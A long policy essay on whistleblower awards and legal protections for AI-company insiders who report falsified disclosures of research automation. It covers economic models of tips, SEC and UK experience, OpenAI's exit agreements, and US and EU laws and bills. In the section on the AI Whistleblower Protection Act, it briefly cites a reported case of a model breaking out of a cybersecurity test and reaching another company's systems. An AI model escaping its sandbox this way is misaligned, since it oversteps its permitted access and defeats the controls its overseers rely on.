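An award raises the first term. If it also makes reporting feel like selling out her colleagues, it lowers *M*, and if *M* falls by more than the expected award, payment produces fewer tips. This danger is greatest when awards are small. With a $1 million sanction, the expected award is only $90,000, and a slight loss of moral satisfaction could cancel that. With a $300 million sanction, she would have to value the lost satisfaction at more than $27 million for payment to backfire.

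The theoretical work that people cite on whether money drives out morals is Heyes and Kapur's *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (2009). They consider three reasons why an unpaid employee might report: to clear their conscience, to benefit society or to make the employer suffer. They find that the best policy depends on which reason is at work, and that the regulator generally should not impose the largest possible penalty or routinely follow up every complaint, even if following up is free. Nobody in their model receives a reward, so it can't show that money drives out morals or predict what a reward would do.

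*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that money made people significantly more likely to report and did not substantially weaken their concern for how others would judge them. Buccirossi and colleagues describe another laboratory study, by Ludger Breuer, in which larger rewards led more people to report tax evasion. Other participants expected this and evaded less.

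The best evidence for the objection comes from a field experiment in Afghanistan, which Fiorin describes in *Reporting Peers’ Wrongdoing*. Education ministry employees were asked to report confidentially whether their colleagues had turned up for work. Some were offered money, and some saw examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face. Of those who saw the penalties and were offered no money, 15% reported a colleague. According to Wallmeier (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, people became less willing to report when there was both a payment for them and a consequence for the colleague. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* also reports an experiment in which financial incentives discouraged reporting in some contexts.

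The Afghan result is hard to dismiss because it involved real employees and real colleagues. But those employees were informing on an equal who might be punished for missing work. An AI engineer would be informing on a company that had deceived a regulator, and the company would pay the fine. She might still feel some of the same reluctance, because her colleagues could lose money if their shares fell. How people respond to a small payment for naming a colleague is also weak evidence of how they would respond to an award of several million dollars.

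Evidence from real frauds favours paying. Buccirossi and colleagues cite a study of large US corporate frauds by Dyck, Morse and Zingales. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in industries such as health care, where the False Claims Act offered rewards, and 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so money can't explain the whole gap, but a strong displacement effect should have made the share lower where rewards were offered. An award that is large relative to *C* will probably bring more tips, while a token award could do harm. A legislature that won't raise a $1 million cap may do better to focus on protecting informants.

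### Must staff complain inside the company first?

The companies that lobbied against the SEC's programme feared that employees would bypass internal hotlines, and Britain's financial regulators have objected to rewards partly for the same reason.

Most people who report go to their employer first, even when the law doesn't require it. *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki, 2018) cites a survey in which 96 of 107 employees who had filed qui tam suits had first complained internally. Among current and former employees who won SEC awards, about 83% had either complained internally or understood that their supervisors or compliance staff already knew. These figures leave out people whose internal complaint solved the problem, so they may understate how common such complaints are. They also can't show whether more people would have complained internally without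 the awards.

In Iwasaki's model, internal complaints first rise and then fall as the outside award grows. Suppose the engineer sees a draft filing with the false 15%, and that seeing the developer send it would trouble her as much as losing $3 million.

1. With a $5 million award and a 30% chance of success, a tip is worth $1.5 million, less than her $2 million personal cost. The developer knows that she won't go to the regulator. It can ignore an internal complaint, so she has little reason to make one.
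2. With a $10 million award, a tip would leave her $1 million ahead. The developer now has to take her seriously. She would rather prevent the false filing, which is worth $3 million to her, than wait for the award.
3. With a $120 million award, which is 30% of $400 million, a tip would leave her $34 million ahead. She says nothing at work, lets the developer file the false report and then sends the tip.

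Awards large enough to win over senior staff or outweigh bribes are therefore well above the level at which Iwasaki expects people to stop complaining internally. Some evidence supports this predicted decline in internal reporting. *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* finds that outside rewards discourage internal reporting, though less among people who care more about others. The effect may be smaller for AI staff if they are unusually worried about the dangers of their work.

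How much this matters depends on who falsified the number. In Iwasaki's model, the employee complains to an objective compliance department that can't be corrupted. Buccirossi and colleagues instead assume that top managers are the wrongdoers, who would learn from an internal complaint that a tip may be coming and have a chance to buy the employee's silence. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that awards should not be conditional on internal reporting.

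Both situations could arise with automation reports. If a data scientist has accidentally left an unreleased model out of the records, an internal complaint can correct the report within a day, and nobody needs a fine or an award. If an executive has replaced 40% with 15%, a complaint to that executive's staff mostly gives the developer time to delete files. The employee often can't tell which has happened, so the law should let her choose. The SEC doesn't require an internal complaint either, but it can reduce the award of someone who interferes with the company's compliance system. An AI law could also protect her place in the queue by treating her tip as though it had arrived on the day of her internal complaint, as long as she goes to the regulator within 60 days.

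An insider would still be tempted to wait. If the penalty applies to every false quarterly report, an insider who keeps quiet through four of them raises the sanction from $400 million to $1.6 billion, and her 30% share from $120 million to $480 million. The regulator would have to cut her share to 7.5% to remove the gain. Under a simpler rule, the regulator would fine the developer for all four reports but pay the insider nothing on any filed more than 60 days after she learned of the lie.

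## Handling false and mistaken tips

Large awards also attract people whose accusations are wrong. A regulator will punish honest developers if it acts on too many of these accusations, but being too suspicious will lead it to ignore insiders whose tips are accurate.

### Invented, mistaken and disputed tips

An employee who invents a violation usually has to forge evidence. The regulator could expose most forgeries by comparing them with the records that the sample duty requires.

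Honest mistakes are harder to avoid. An engineer may judge the whole company by her own team. A data scientist may find an internal estimate of 40% without realising it came from an abandoned draft of the method. The legal scholar Amanda Rose, whom Buccirossi and colleagues quote, thinks that outright fabrication is unlikely but that a large bounty could lead people to see honest conduct as suspicious.

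When a company's disclosure relies on ratings, disputes over definitions are likely to be the most common problem. At Anthropic, for example, hundreds of employees could sincerely believe that much of the company's research belongs one level higher on its automation scale. They would have real documents and accurate memories, but the company's disclosure might still be true. Requiring companies to report counts instead would prevent most of these disputes. The typical mistaken tip would then come from someone who saw only part of the company.

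### Penalties for lying

Wrong tips weaken deterrence when they lead to fines, because developers can then be punished even if their disclosures are honest. Buccirossi and colleagues use a three-step model to study how to prevent this.

1. A firm learns how much it could gain from breaking the law and decides whether to do so.
2. An employee who knows what the firm did decides whether to accuse it, truthfully or falsely.
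3. A court convicts or acquits the firm. After a conviction the firm pays a fine and the employee receives an award. After an acquittal the employee pays a penalty for lying.

Let *L* be the penalty for lying. As before, *A* is the award, *C* is the employee's personal cost, and *q* and *e* are the chances that a true and a false accusation succeed. Accusing a guilty firm pays when *q* × *A* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *L* + *C*, and the same holds for an innocent firm with *e* in place of *q*. The employee therefore accuses only guilty firms when

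*e* / (1 − *e*) < (*L* + *C*) / (*A* − *C*) < *q* / (1 − *q*).

The middle term compares what she loses if the accusation fails with what she gains if it succeeds. She accuses everyone if it is too low and no one if it is too high. The award must also exceed *C*, the model's minimum award when the law cannot fully prevent retaliation. Changing the penalty cannot make up for a smaller award.

In the running example, a 10% share of the $400 million fine gives an award of $40 million. If the personal cost is $2 million, *q* is 30% and *e* is 10%, the penalty for lying has to be between about $2.2 million and $14.3 million. With a 30% share, the award is $120 million and the penalty has to be at least $11.1 million. Few engineers could pay that, so a fine would not deter them from inventing a tip. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that schemes with large awards need criminal penalties for knowingly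 false accusations. American informants already submit tips under penalty of perjury, and the paper suggests that Europe's milder penalties may explain some of the opposition to awards there.

A penalty for every failed tip would also punish honest informants, since seven in ten true tips fail in this example. In a more realistic version of the model, the employee pays only if a second court convicts her of lying. Suppose that court convicts half of the liars but only 2% of the honest informants whose tips failed. The penalty needed to deter invented tips at a $120 million award then rises to about $22 million, but an honest informant's expected loss from it falls from $7.8 million to about $0.3 million, which makes the separate trial clearly better for an AI law.

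Neither version covers mistakes, because the employee in the model always knows the truth. Someone who misreads a spreadsheet doesn't think she is lying, so the penalty won't stop her. If the law punished mistakes as well, it would deter people who are right but unsure from reporting.

The German payments company Wirecard shows how harmful suspicion of accusers can be. Its shares fell from €104 to less than €2 in nine days in June 2020, after it admitted it could not find $2 billion. Critics had accused it of suspect accounting in 2008, 2015 and 2016. *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) recounts that Wirecard responded each time by alleging market manipulation, and that the German regulator pursued the critics instead of the company.

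### How much proof to demand

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a court or regulator imposes a sanction. A stricter standard protects honest developers but lets more dishonest ones escape sanctions. The table uses invented success rates to show how the scheme fails if the standard is too strict or too lenient. The informant receives $40 million if the tip succeeds, pays $4 million if it fails, and loses another $2 million either way, so reporting is profitable on average when the chance of success is above about 14%.

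| Standard of proof | True tips that succeed | False tips that succeed | Who reports | Extra expected fine for lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 10% | 0.2% | Nobody | $0 |
| Moderate | 30% | 2% | Only people with true tips | $120 million |
| Very lax | 50% | 30% | Anyone, whether or not the tip is true | $80 million |

The developer gains $100 million from a false report, so only the moderate standard deters it. Under the lax standard, its expected fine for lying is larger, at $200 million, but it also expects to pay $120 million if it is honest, so lying adds only $80 million. Buccirossi and colleagues write in their introduction that a firm facing too lax a standard always breaks the law. Their equations support only the weaker claim that more firms break it, because some firms would still gain less than the extra fine.

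The paper also warns against introducing awards where courts are inaccurate. A vague reporting duty could make even a good court inaccurate, because the judge would have to decide what "led by AI" means before deciding whether the developer lied. The records that the sample duty requires would therefore do more to prevent wrong verdicts than any change to the standard of proof.

Payment can also make a witness less convincing. Officials in the US Justice Department's antitrust division opposed awards in 2011 partly for this reason. Nyreröd and Spagnolo suggest paying the person who first reports a cartel and calling a different, unpaid participant to testify. An AI regulator could similarly pay one insider and call some of the other nine employees who knew the true figure. It would need their testimony less if the paid insider supplied the files.

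### How often a tip is right

Suppose that one report in five is false and that a false report draws at least one tip 89% of the time. That would happen if each of the ten insiders had an independent 20% chance of reporting, far above the 3% assumed earlier, so it describes a scheme whose awards work very well. If honest reports draw tips with probability *h*, the chance that a report with a tip against it is really false is

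(0.2 × 0.89) / (0.2 × 0.89 + 0.8 × *h*).

The forty reports that the regulator receives each year would then divide as follows.

| | *h* = 5% | *h* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| False reports that draw a tip | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Honest reports that draw a tip | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| Chance that a tip is right | 82% | 43% |

A small increase in each person's chance of sending a wrong tip is enough to move from the first column to the second. With ten potential informants at an honest developer, that chance only has to rise from 0.5% to 3.5%. With a hundred engineers who each see part of the work, a chance of about one in 280 per person produces a 30% chance of at least one wrong tip.

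If the regulator audited every report that drew a tip, it would carry out about 17 audits a year in the second case, more than the ten or so random audits that could have deterred the developer without any informants. Tips would therefore not save the regulator staff, although each audit would achieve more. The 17 audits would find about seven false reports, while ten random audits would find about two.

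The result also depends heavily on true tips being common. If each insider had a 3% chance of tipping off the regulator about a false report, only about 26% of false reports would draw a tip. If 30% of honest reports also drew one, a tip would be right only 18% of the time, and the regulator would do slightly better by choosing reports at random.

Successful deterrence also makes tips less reliable, because fewer disclosures are false. If only one disclosure in twenty were false, the 82% in the table would fall to 48% and the 43% to about 14%. A regulator that saw a larger share of its tips turn out to be wrong might mistakenly conclude that its informants had become less honest.

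Cutting the award to reduce false tips may deter the wrong informants. Nyreröd and Spagnolo point out that low awards can attract people with poor information who lose little by reporting, while failing to persuade people with good information who would lose a lot. An engineer who has already left the industry might send in a guess for $100,000, but that would be too little for the manager who runs the ratings to risk her career.

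### Sifting the tips

A cheaper approach is to check each tip in stages and spend more only on those that survive.

1. The informant signs a statement under penalty of perjury. It identifies the report and the clause that the developer broke, and separates what the informant saw from what they inferred.
2. The informant supplies documents, such as the internal rating file, or explains where the developer keeps them. Someone who cannot safely copy a file should still be able to report.
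3. An engineer and a lawyer at the regulator compare the evidence with the filing. They check whether both figures cover the same quarter, models and definition. If the informant only disagrees with the definition, they close the case and pass the complaint to whoever drafts the rules.
4. The regulator requests the developer's list of work items and the 1,000 sampled ratings, then has its own staff rate some of the items again. It opens a full audit if the results differ by more than chance and the permitted error can explain.

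Suppose the first three stages keep 80% of the correct tips and 10% of the mistaken ones. In the harder case above, the number of reports needing a records request falls from 17 to about seven, and 86% of the remaining tips are correct, but the regulator also drops one or two correct tips a year.

Handling tips in stages also makes it easier to choose a standard of proof. The regulator can require fairly little evidence before it asks for records and much more before it imposes a fine. In the model of Buccirossi and colleagues, every accusation goes straight to trial, so the same standard has to apply to both decisions.

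Counting accusations is a poor substitute for these checks. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person who could commit several offences, each seen by a different witness. If conviction requires two accusations and the punishment is severe, the offender commits at most one offence. The witness to it expects to be the only accuser and to suffer retaliation without getting a conviction, so she has less reason to report. Accusations then depend more on grudges than on guilt, and even many of them can be weak evidence of guilt.

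Ten employees who all know the same false figure don't face that problem. But a developer might leave a model out of one team's records and bundle tasks in another's, and each team would see only its own part. The regulator should judge each alleged falsehood on its own records, which is close to one of Pei and Strulovici's remedies. They also consider paying a lone accuser whose case fails. This makes accusations more informative, but it costs public money and gives the accuser and the accused a reason to collude.

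The SEC has separate staff for reviewing tips and assessing awards. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), lawyers, accountants and market specialists in its Office of Market Intelligence review the tips. The whistleblower office had about 30 people, including four contractors and 18 lawyers who were not managers. It mainly handled award claims, though it also returned more than 3,000 calls from the public.

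An AI regulator would need far fewer people, but they would have to understand version-control systems and model evaluations. If two people spent two weeks on each of 17 tips, and three people spent six weeks on each of seven records requests, the regulator would need four or five full-time staff for this work. Those times are guesses, and a large number of tips from the public would add to the work. The regulator could prevent some mistakes by advising people before they report, which Beri and Baker recommend for people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. For example, an engineer could learn in one call that heavy use of AI on her own team proves nothing about the company as a whole.

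### Why few awards do not mean many false tips

The SEC received roughly 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and gave awards to 47 recipients. Without the tips from those two people, there was about one award for every 230 tips. Including them changes the ratio to about one in 530, which makes it look as though nearly all of the tips were worthless.

The remaining gap still doesn't measure how many tips were wrong. Awards come years after tips, so most of the 47 had reported well before 2024. Informants also have to apply for an award, and the SEC received only 396 applications that year. A true tip can earn nothing because the violation was small, someone else reported it first, or the SEC lacked the staff to pursue it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) reported in 2014 that fewer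 than 1% of their whistleblowing cases led to fines, and that most disclosures led to supervisory action rather than enforcement.

The 2024 report gives better evidence about the tips that succeeded. Of the 47 people whose tips succeeded, 27 had caused the SEC to open an investigation or examination, and 20 had contributed significantly to one already under way. About 62% were insiders. Informants classified only 8% of all tips as being about corporate disclosures and financial statements, the category closest to false disclosures about AI research automation.

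The SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous award claims. It barred one person in fiscal 2024 and five in 2025. These bars are a poor measure of false tips because the SEC imposes them for baseless requests for money rather than baseless accusations.

To estimate its real error rate, a regulator would have to investigate a random sample of the tips it would normally reject. An AI regulator that rejects about ten tips a year could fully investigate two or three of them. It would take several years to learn much, but the results would show whether its screening was discarding good evidence.

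### Britain's dispute over rewards

The best-known official case against rewards is *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), which the FCA and PRA wrote for a parliamentary committee. Staff from both regulators had visited the American agencies in autumn 2013, and the FCA had lent an employee to the SEC. The two regulators concluded that rewards would be unlikely to increase the number or quality of disclosures.

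Several of the regulators' objections concerned false tips. Rewards might attract opportunists who passed on rumours and damaged innocent people's reputations. Courts might distrust paid witnesses. Some people might draw others into a crime in order to report it. The regulators also objected that the American schemes were costly to run, paid only a handful of people and gave other whistleblowers no extra protection. They expected whistleblowing cases at the FCA to reach about 1,200 in 2014 after several years of rapid growth, even though the FCA offered no payment.

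Entrapment is a particular concern in an AI scheme because a data scientist who prepares the filing could secretly leave a model out of the records and then report the omission. The law should deny an award to anyone who caused the falsehood, but make an exception for staff who acted on a manager's orders, because they are often the best witnesses.

Buccirossi and colleagues reply that the regulators offered no evidence for their pessimism and overlooked existing research, including the study of corporate frauds by Dyck, Morse and Zingales and a laboratory experiment in which rewards broke up cartels. *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* (2021), also by Nyreröd and Spagnolo, argues more broadly that much official criticism lacks evidence or contradicts the evidence that exists.

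The economists are right that the regulators went too far in concluding that rewards "will not encourage whistleblowing". But in 2014 the regulators could more easily defend their narrower statement that nobody had shown an increase in disclosures within financial services. The SEC's programme was three years old, and most of the studies the economists cite concerned other industries or laboratory games. The evidence that the programme reduces false accounting came later.

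Nyreröd and Spagnolo find "little to no evidence" that fabricated tips are common in the American programmes, but their source is the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for rewards. The SEC's annual reports don't give the share of tips that prove false. Fabrication may well be rare, but nobody has measured it properly. Nyreröd and Spagnolo also estimate, very roughly, that the SEC spends $2,263 on an average tip and gains $60,498 in sanctions from it. Tips about research automation would cost much more to check, since the SEC's average includes thousands of tips that its staff can presumably dismiss in minutes.

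A minister repeated the 2014 conclusion in the House of Lords in November 2017 but added that an upcoming review could consider the American approach, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 27th November 2017* (2017). In *Creating an Effective Anti-Corruption Program* (2018), the National Whistleblower Center complained that officials were still using the conclusion to reject rewards.

Other British authorities do pay. The Competition and Markets Authority offers money for information about cartels. Its chair called the £100,000 limit far too low in 2019, and the authority raised it to £250,000 in 2023. According to Whistleblowers Blog, the tax authority, HMRC, has long paid informants at its discretion, considering the tax recovered and the time saved. In November 2025 HMRC began offering 15 to 30% of the tax it collects in large cases, which is close to the American model that the financial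 regulators had rejected.

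## Protecting informants, and what the law now offers AI staff

An employer can retaliate the day after a tip, but an award comes years later and only if the case succeeds. Protecting informants lowers the reward they need to come forward. If an insider has a 30% chance of success and would receive 30% of the sanction, every $1 million by which the law reduces her personal cost lowers the sanction needed to make reporting worthwhile by about $11 million.

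### How a developer can keep staff silent

Outsiders learned how OpenAI silenced departing staff because one employee refused to sign its exit agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at the company for two years and announced his resignation in April 2024. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, reports that he confirmed in May on the forum LessWrong that he had turned down the agreement. He refused even though the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

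Six days later, Vox published the terms. People who signed could never criticise OpenAI or mention that the agreement existed. People who refused, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing equity that had already vested. OpenAI seems to have used these terms since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed.

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It then dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including him, had signed off on it.

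Kokotajlo remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. For automation reports, that agreement matters more than the non-disparagement agreement, because an engineer who sends a regulator the internal rating file is disclosing confidential information, not criticising her employer.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI risks. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. They alleged, among other things, that the agreements required staff to give up any future whistleblower award and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.

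OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements, and Senator Grassley later asked how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities. The public still doesn't know whether the SEC acted. OpenAI has since published its policy, which states that staff may report to agencies such as the SEC, though AIWI doubts that the policy's promises not to retaliate are legally binding.

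Anthropic had similar terms in its severance agreements and began removing them in June 2024. In a January 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that its agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero because they had published no such assurance. Even Anthropic's promise might not protect someone who exposes a false automation figure, since the company could argue that the figure isn't a safety matter.

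Developers also control when staff can sell their shares. Employees of a private company usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for buyers to purchase their shares. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this gives the company leverage over anyone who still holds equity. A developer could exclude an informant from the next offer without dismissing her or cancelling any of her shares. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported pay, with 44 to 57% of it ($245,000 to $317,000) in equity. An engineer may be unable to spend that portion without the company's cooperation.

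Dismissal is the bluntest form of retaliation, and outsiders can rarely tell why someone was fired. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whichever account is true, almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, as Sayidali and colleagues observe, and coworkers who are thinking of reporting something will have noticed that difficulty.

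### What current law protects

Suppose one of the ten employees in the running example tells a regulator that the true share is 40%, not 15%. Because she isn't warning of an imminent danger, her legal protection depends mainly on whether the false figure broke a law.

| Law | What the insider must report | Would it protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | A suspected breach of a law or regulation | Yes, if the false figure broke one |
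| California's SB 53 | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Only if the figure broke SB 53 and her job is to manage critical safety risks |
| New York's whistleblower law | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Yes, if the figure broke a law and she works in New York |
| EU whistleblower directive | A breach of the AI Act or certain other EU laws | Only if the figure broke EU law and she works under European employment law |
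| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Fraud against investors, or a breach of SEC rules | Only if her employer is a listed company and the figure misled investors |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Yes, if the figure broke a federal law |

Section 1102.5 is the most useful to the informant because most leading US developers are based in California and the section covers breaches of both state and federal law. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that her employer broke the law, so she can make an honest mistake about a spreadsheet and still be protected. The standard for an award is much higher, because the regulator has to win the case.

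The section also helps an employee whose employer gives another reason for firing her. Suppose she sends her tip in March and the developer fires her in April, citing poor performance. She has to show that the tip probably contributed to the decision. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. Another California law, SB 497, makes the first step easier by presuming retaliation when the employer acts within 90 days of the report. The developer could still win if it had two years of bad reviews on file, but probably not if her first bad review came a week after the tip.

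Ninety days is a short time for AI staff, though. A developer could wait until day 91 to retaliate, or could exclude her from a tender offer in November. She could still sue, but she would have to prove the connection to her report herself.

The section's main weakness is that it covers only suspected lawbreaking. If the developer published the 15% voluntarily and deceived neither investors nor a government agency, it may have broken no law, and she could lose her job without a remedy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, consider this the most important gap in current protection. In their example, a developer might not clearly be breaking the law even if it found that its model could plan devastating cyberattacks, added safeguards that its own staff considered easy to get around, and misrepresented the test results in public.

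SB 53 was supposed to fill the gap for AI, but apart from breaches of the Act itself, it covers only extreme dangers. To report such a danger, an employee must reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a danger from a catastrophic risk, one of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and an understated percentage falls far short of that. She could argue instead that the figure broke the Act's ban on false statements, but the developer would dispute that. The Act also protects only employees who assess or manage critical safety risks, which may exclude a data scientist who compiles the automation index. It does require large developers to offer the employees it covers an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their reports.

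New York's law protects people who report a substantial danger even if nobody has broken a law, and it covers former employees and independent contractors. That makes it better than California's for someone who fears what a model could do, but it adds little for someone who knows only that a disclosed number is false. The state's attorney general opened a reporting portal in 2026, which gives insiders somewhere to send evidence but doesn't change which reports the law protects.

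The European Commission's AI Office has a whistleblowing channel specifically for AI, and legal protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act was due to begin in August 2026. The EU directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Those deadlines are worth copying because, as Ganz and Koch argue, people mostly stay silent when they expect nothing to happen. But the directive works through the employment laws of EU countries, so it would probably not protect an engineer in San Francisco. Even a colleague in Paris would need to show that the 15% figure breached the AI Act, for example because the developer gave it to the Commission in response to a formal request.

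Two federal laws also offer some protection. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may cover staff of listed companies whose reports involve fraud against shareholders. Ganz and Koch cite as a model a criminal statute that goes further in one respect: managers can be imprisoned if they deliberately harm someone for giving a law-enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime. A knowing lie to a federal agency can be a federal crime, but an insider can't start a prosecution herself, and a prosecution wouldn't restore her equity.

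### The bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be the first federal law to protect AI staff specifically. The bill, now before the U.S. Congress, would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening, harassing or blacklisting someone for a protected report. The ban on blacklisting matters because the industry has few leading employers. A worker who won her case could recover double back pay and legal fees. Her employer could not force her into private arbitration. She would have six years to bring a claim, according to Legal 500.

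The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* defines an "AI violation" in two ways. The first is a breach of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI. This part would cover our employee if Congress had required the automation report, and probably if the developer had knowingly lied to a federal agency in a voluntary one. It would not cover her if the developer had sent the false 15% figure only to California, because that would breach only state law. She would then have to rely on section 1102.5.

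The second is a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An employee who had foreseen the escape could have described a specific model and how it might cause harm, whereas our employee has only a percentage to report. She could argue that the developer hid its automation to avoid safety rules, but she would still have to identify the danger those rules would have addressed.

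Supporters have tried several routes to get the bill through Congress. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups urged the committee's chairman to back it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but it was still pending in early November.

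The defence bill was also unfinished. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain after elections in which the Republicans lost both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still negotiating over the bill on 1 December and that chip exports had become the main AI dispute. If Congress doesn't pass the protections before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

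The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, might help our employee more. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish information, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, is now rewriting it. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models.

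If those requirements included a figure like the one in the running example, reporting a false 15% would break federal law. Section 1102.5 would then protect an employee in California from the first day, whether or not Congress passed Grassley's bill. A clear reporting duty helps this kind of informant more than another law against retaliation would, but neither bill would pay her.

### Who would pay her today

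Probably nobody would pay an employee for reporting a false disclosure about AI research automation. The SEC is the most likely source of an award, but only if the developer deceived investors. Its AI cases so far mostly concern exaggeration. In 2024 it settled with two investment advisers that had overstated their use of AI, for a combined $400,000, well below the $1 million in sanctions that an award requires.

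If a developer told investors the true figure of 40% but told a safety regulator it was 15%, an employee who reported the lie would not qualify for an SEC award on that basis alone. She could argue that the developer also misled investors by hiding the risk that it would be caught. That argument gets stronger as the possible fine grows, since a $400 million fine might matter to shareholders but a $1 million fine under SB 53 would not. If the figure was a condition of a federal contract, she could sue under the False Claims Act instead.

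Other payments are either too small or reward different kinds of tips. The Justice Department's payments of $10,000 to $30,000 in 2026 would equal roughly one to three weeks' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. A California bill, AB 2021, proposed awards of 15 to 33% for tips about privacy violations, but a false research figure isn't a privacy violation. The proposed export-control awards would go to people who expose chip smuggling. That proposal isn't among the four chip bills that Lau and colleagues name as sources for the final defence bill.

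AIWI offers grants for the legal defence of AI whistleblowers and helps them find lawyers who work for free. This support reduces the personal burden of reporting and, unlike an award, doesn't depend on a successful case. But it is charity and can't replace several million dollars in lost equity.

### A ban on silencing agreements

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judge that Grassley's bill already has most of what a strong AI whistleblower law needs. They propose amendments on what people may report, who counts as a whistleblower, penalties, remedies and reporting channels.

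The bill makes a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against someone who has made a protected report. That helps in court, but an employee who is still deciding whether to report may not know about this protection, or may not want to spend two years proving that it applies. A March report from the Government Accountability Office, which Sayidali and colleagues cite, found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them.

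SEC Rule 21F-17 makes the obstruction itself an offence. The SEC can fine a company for imposing a silencing agreement even if the company never enforces it and no employee can show that it kept them quiet. The agency brought a record number of these cases in fiscal 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The amendments AIWI published would add a similar ban to the federal bill. Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities violations, so an AI developer could forbid its staff to talk to a safety regulator without breaking the rule.

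The penalty for using a gag clause has to exceed what the clause saves the developer. If a gag clause halves each insider's chance of sending a good tip, from 3% to 1.5%, the chance of at least one such tip from ten insiders falls from 26% to 14%. With a $400 million sanction, the clause saves a lying developer about $49 million on average, so an $18 million penalty would not deter it.

On the other hand, a silencing agreement is much easier to prove than a false figure. Every employee has a copy, and a regulator can read it in an afternoon. A scheme could pay a modest award to employees who expose one. This would also give the regulator a case to publicise before it receives its first tip about a false report.

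A ban of this kind leaves nearly all of a developer's confidentiality rules in place. Employers object that they need strict confidentiality to protect research worth billions of dollars from rivals and foreign spies. The contract could still forbid staff to talk to competitors, journalists or friends, as long as it stated clearly that they may report to the authorities and keep any award. The developer would mainly have to rewrite its contracts.

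### Protecting equity

Existing law may let a court compensate a whistleblower for lost equity, but a court might dismiss the value of shares in a private company as speculative. For the median Anthropic engineer, double back pay for each year out of work is between $480,000 and $624,000 if it covers only salary, and about $1.1 million if it includes equity.

Neither sum covers shares she had already earned, which is what Kokotajlo nearly lost. Sayidali and colleagues would add one sentence to the bill naming equity clawback as a form of retaliation. I would extend it to exclusion from a tender offer, which can do the same harm even if she keeps her shares. The law could also require courts to value private shares at the price in the latest tender offer or funding round, so she wouldn't have to pay an expert to argue about their value.

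A developer could still cancel the equity of someone who steals its secrets or forges evidence, because the law would forbid only a cancellation that punished a protected report. Someone who forged her evidence would not be protected, because she could not reasonably believe it.

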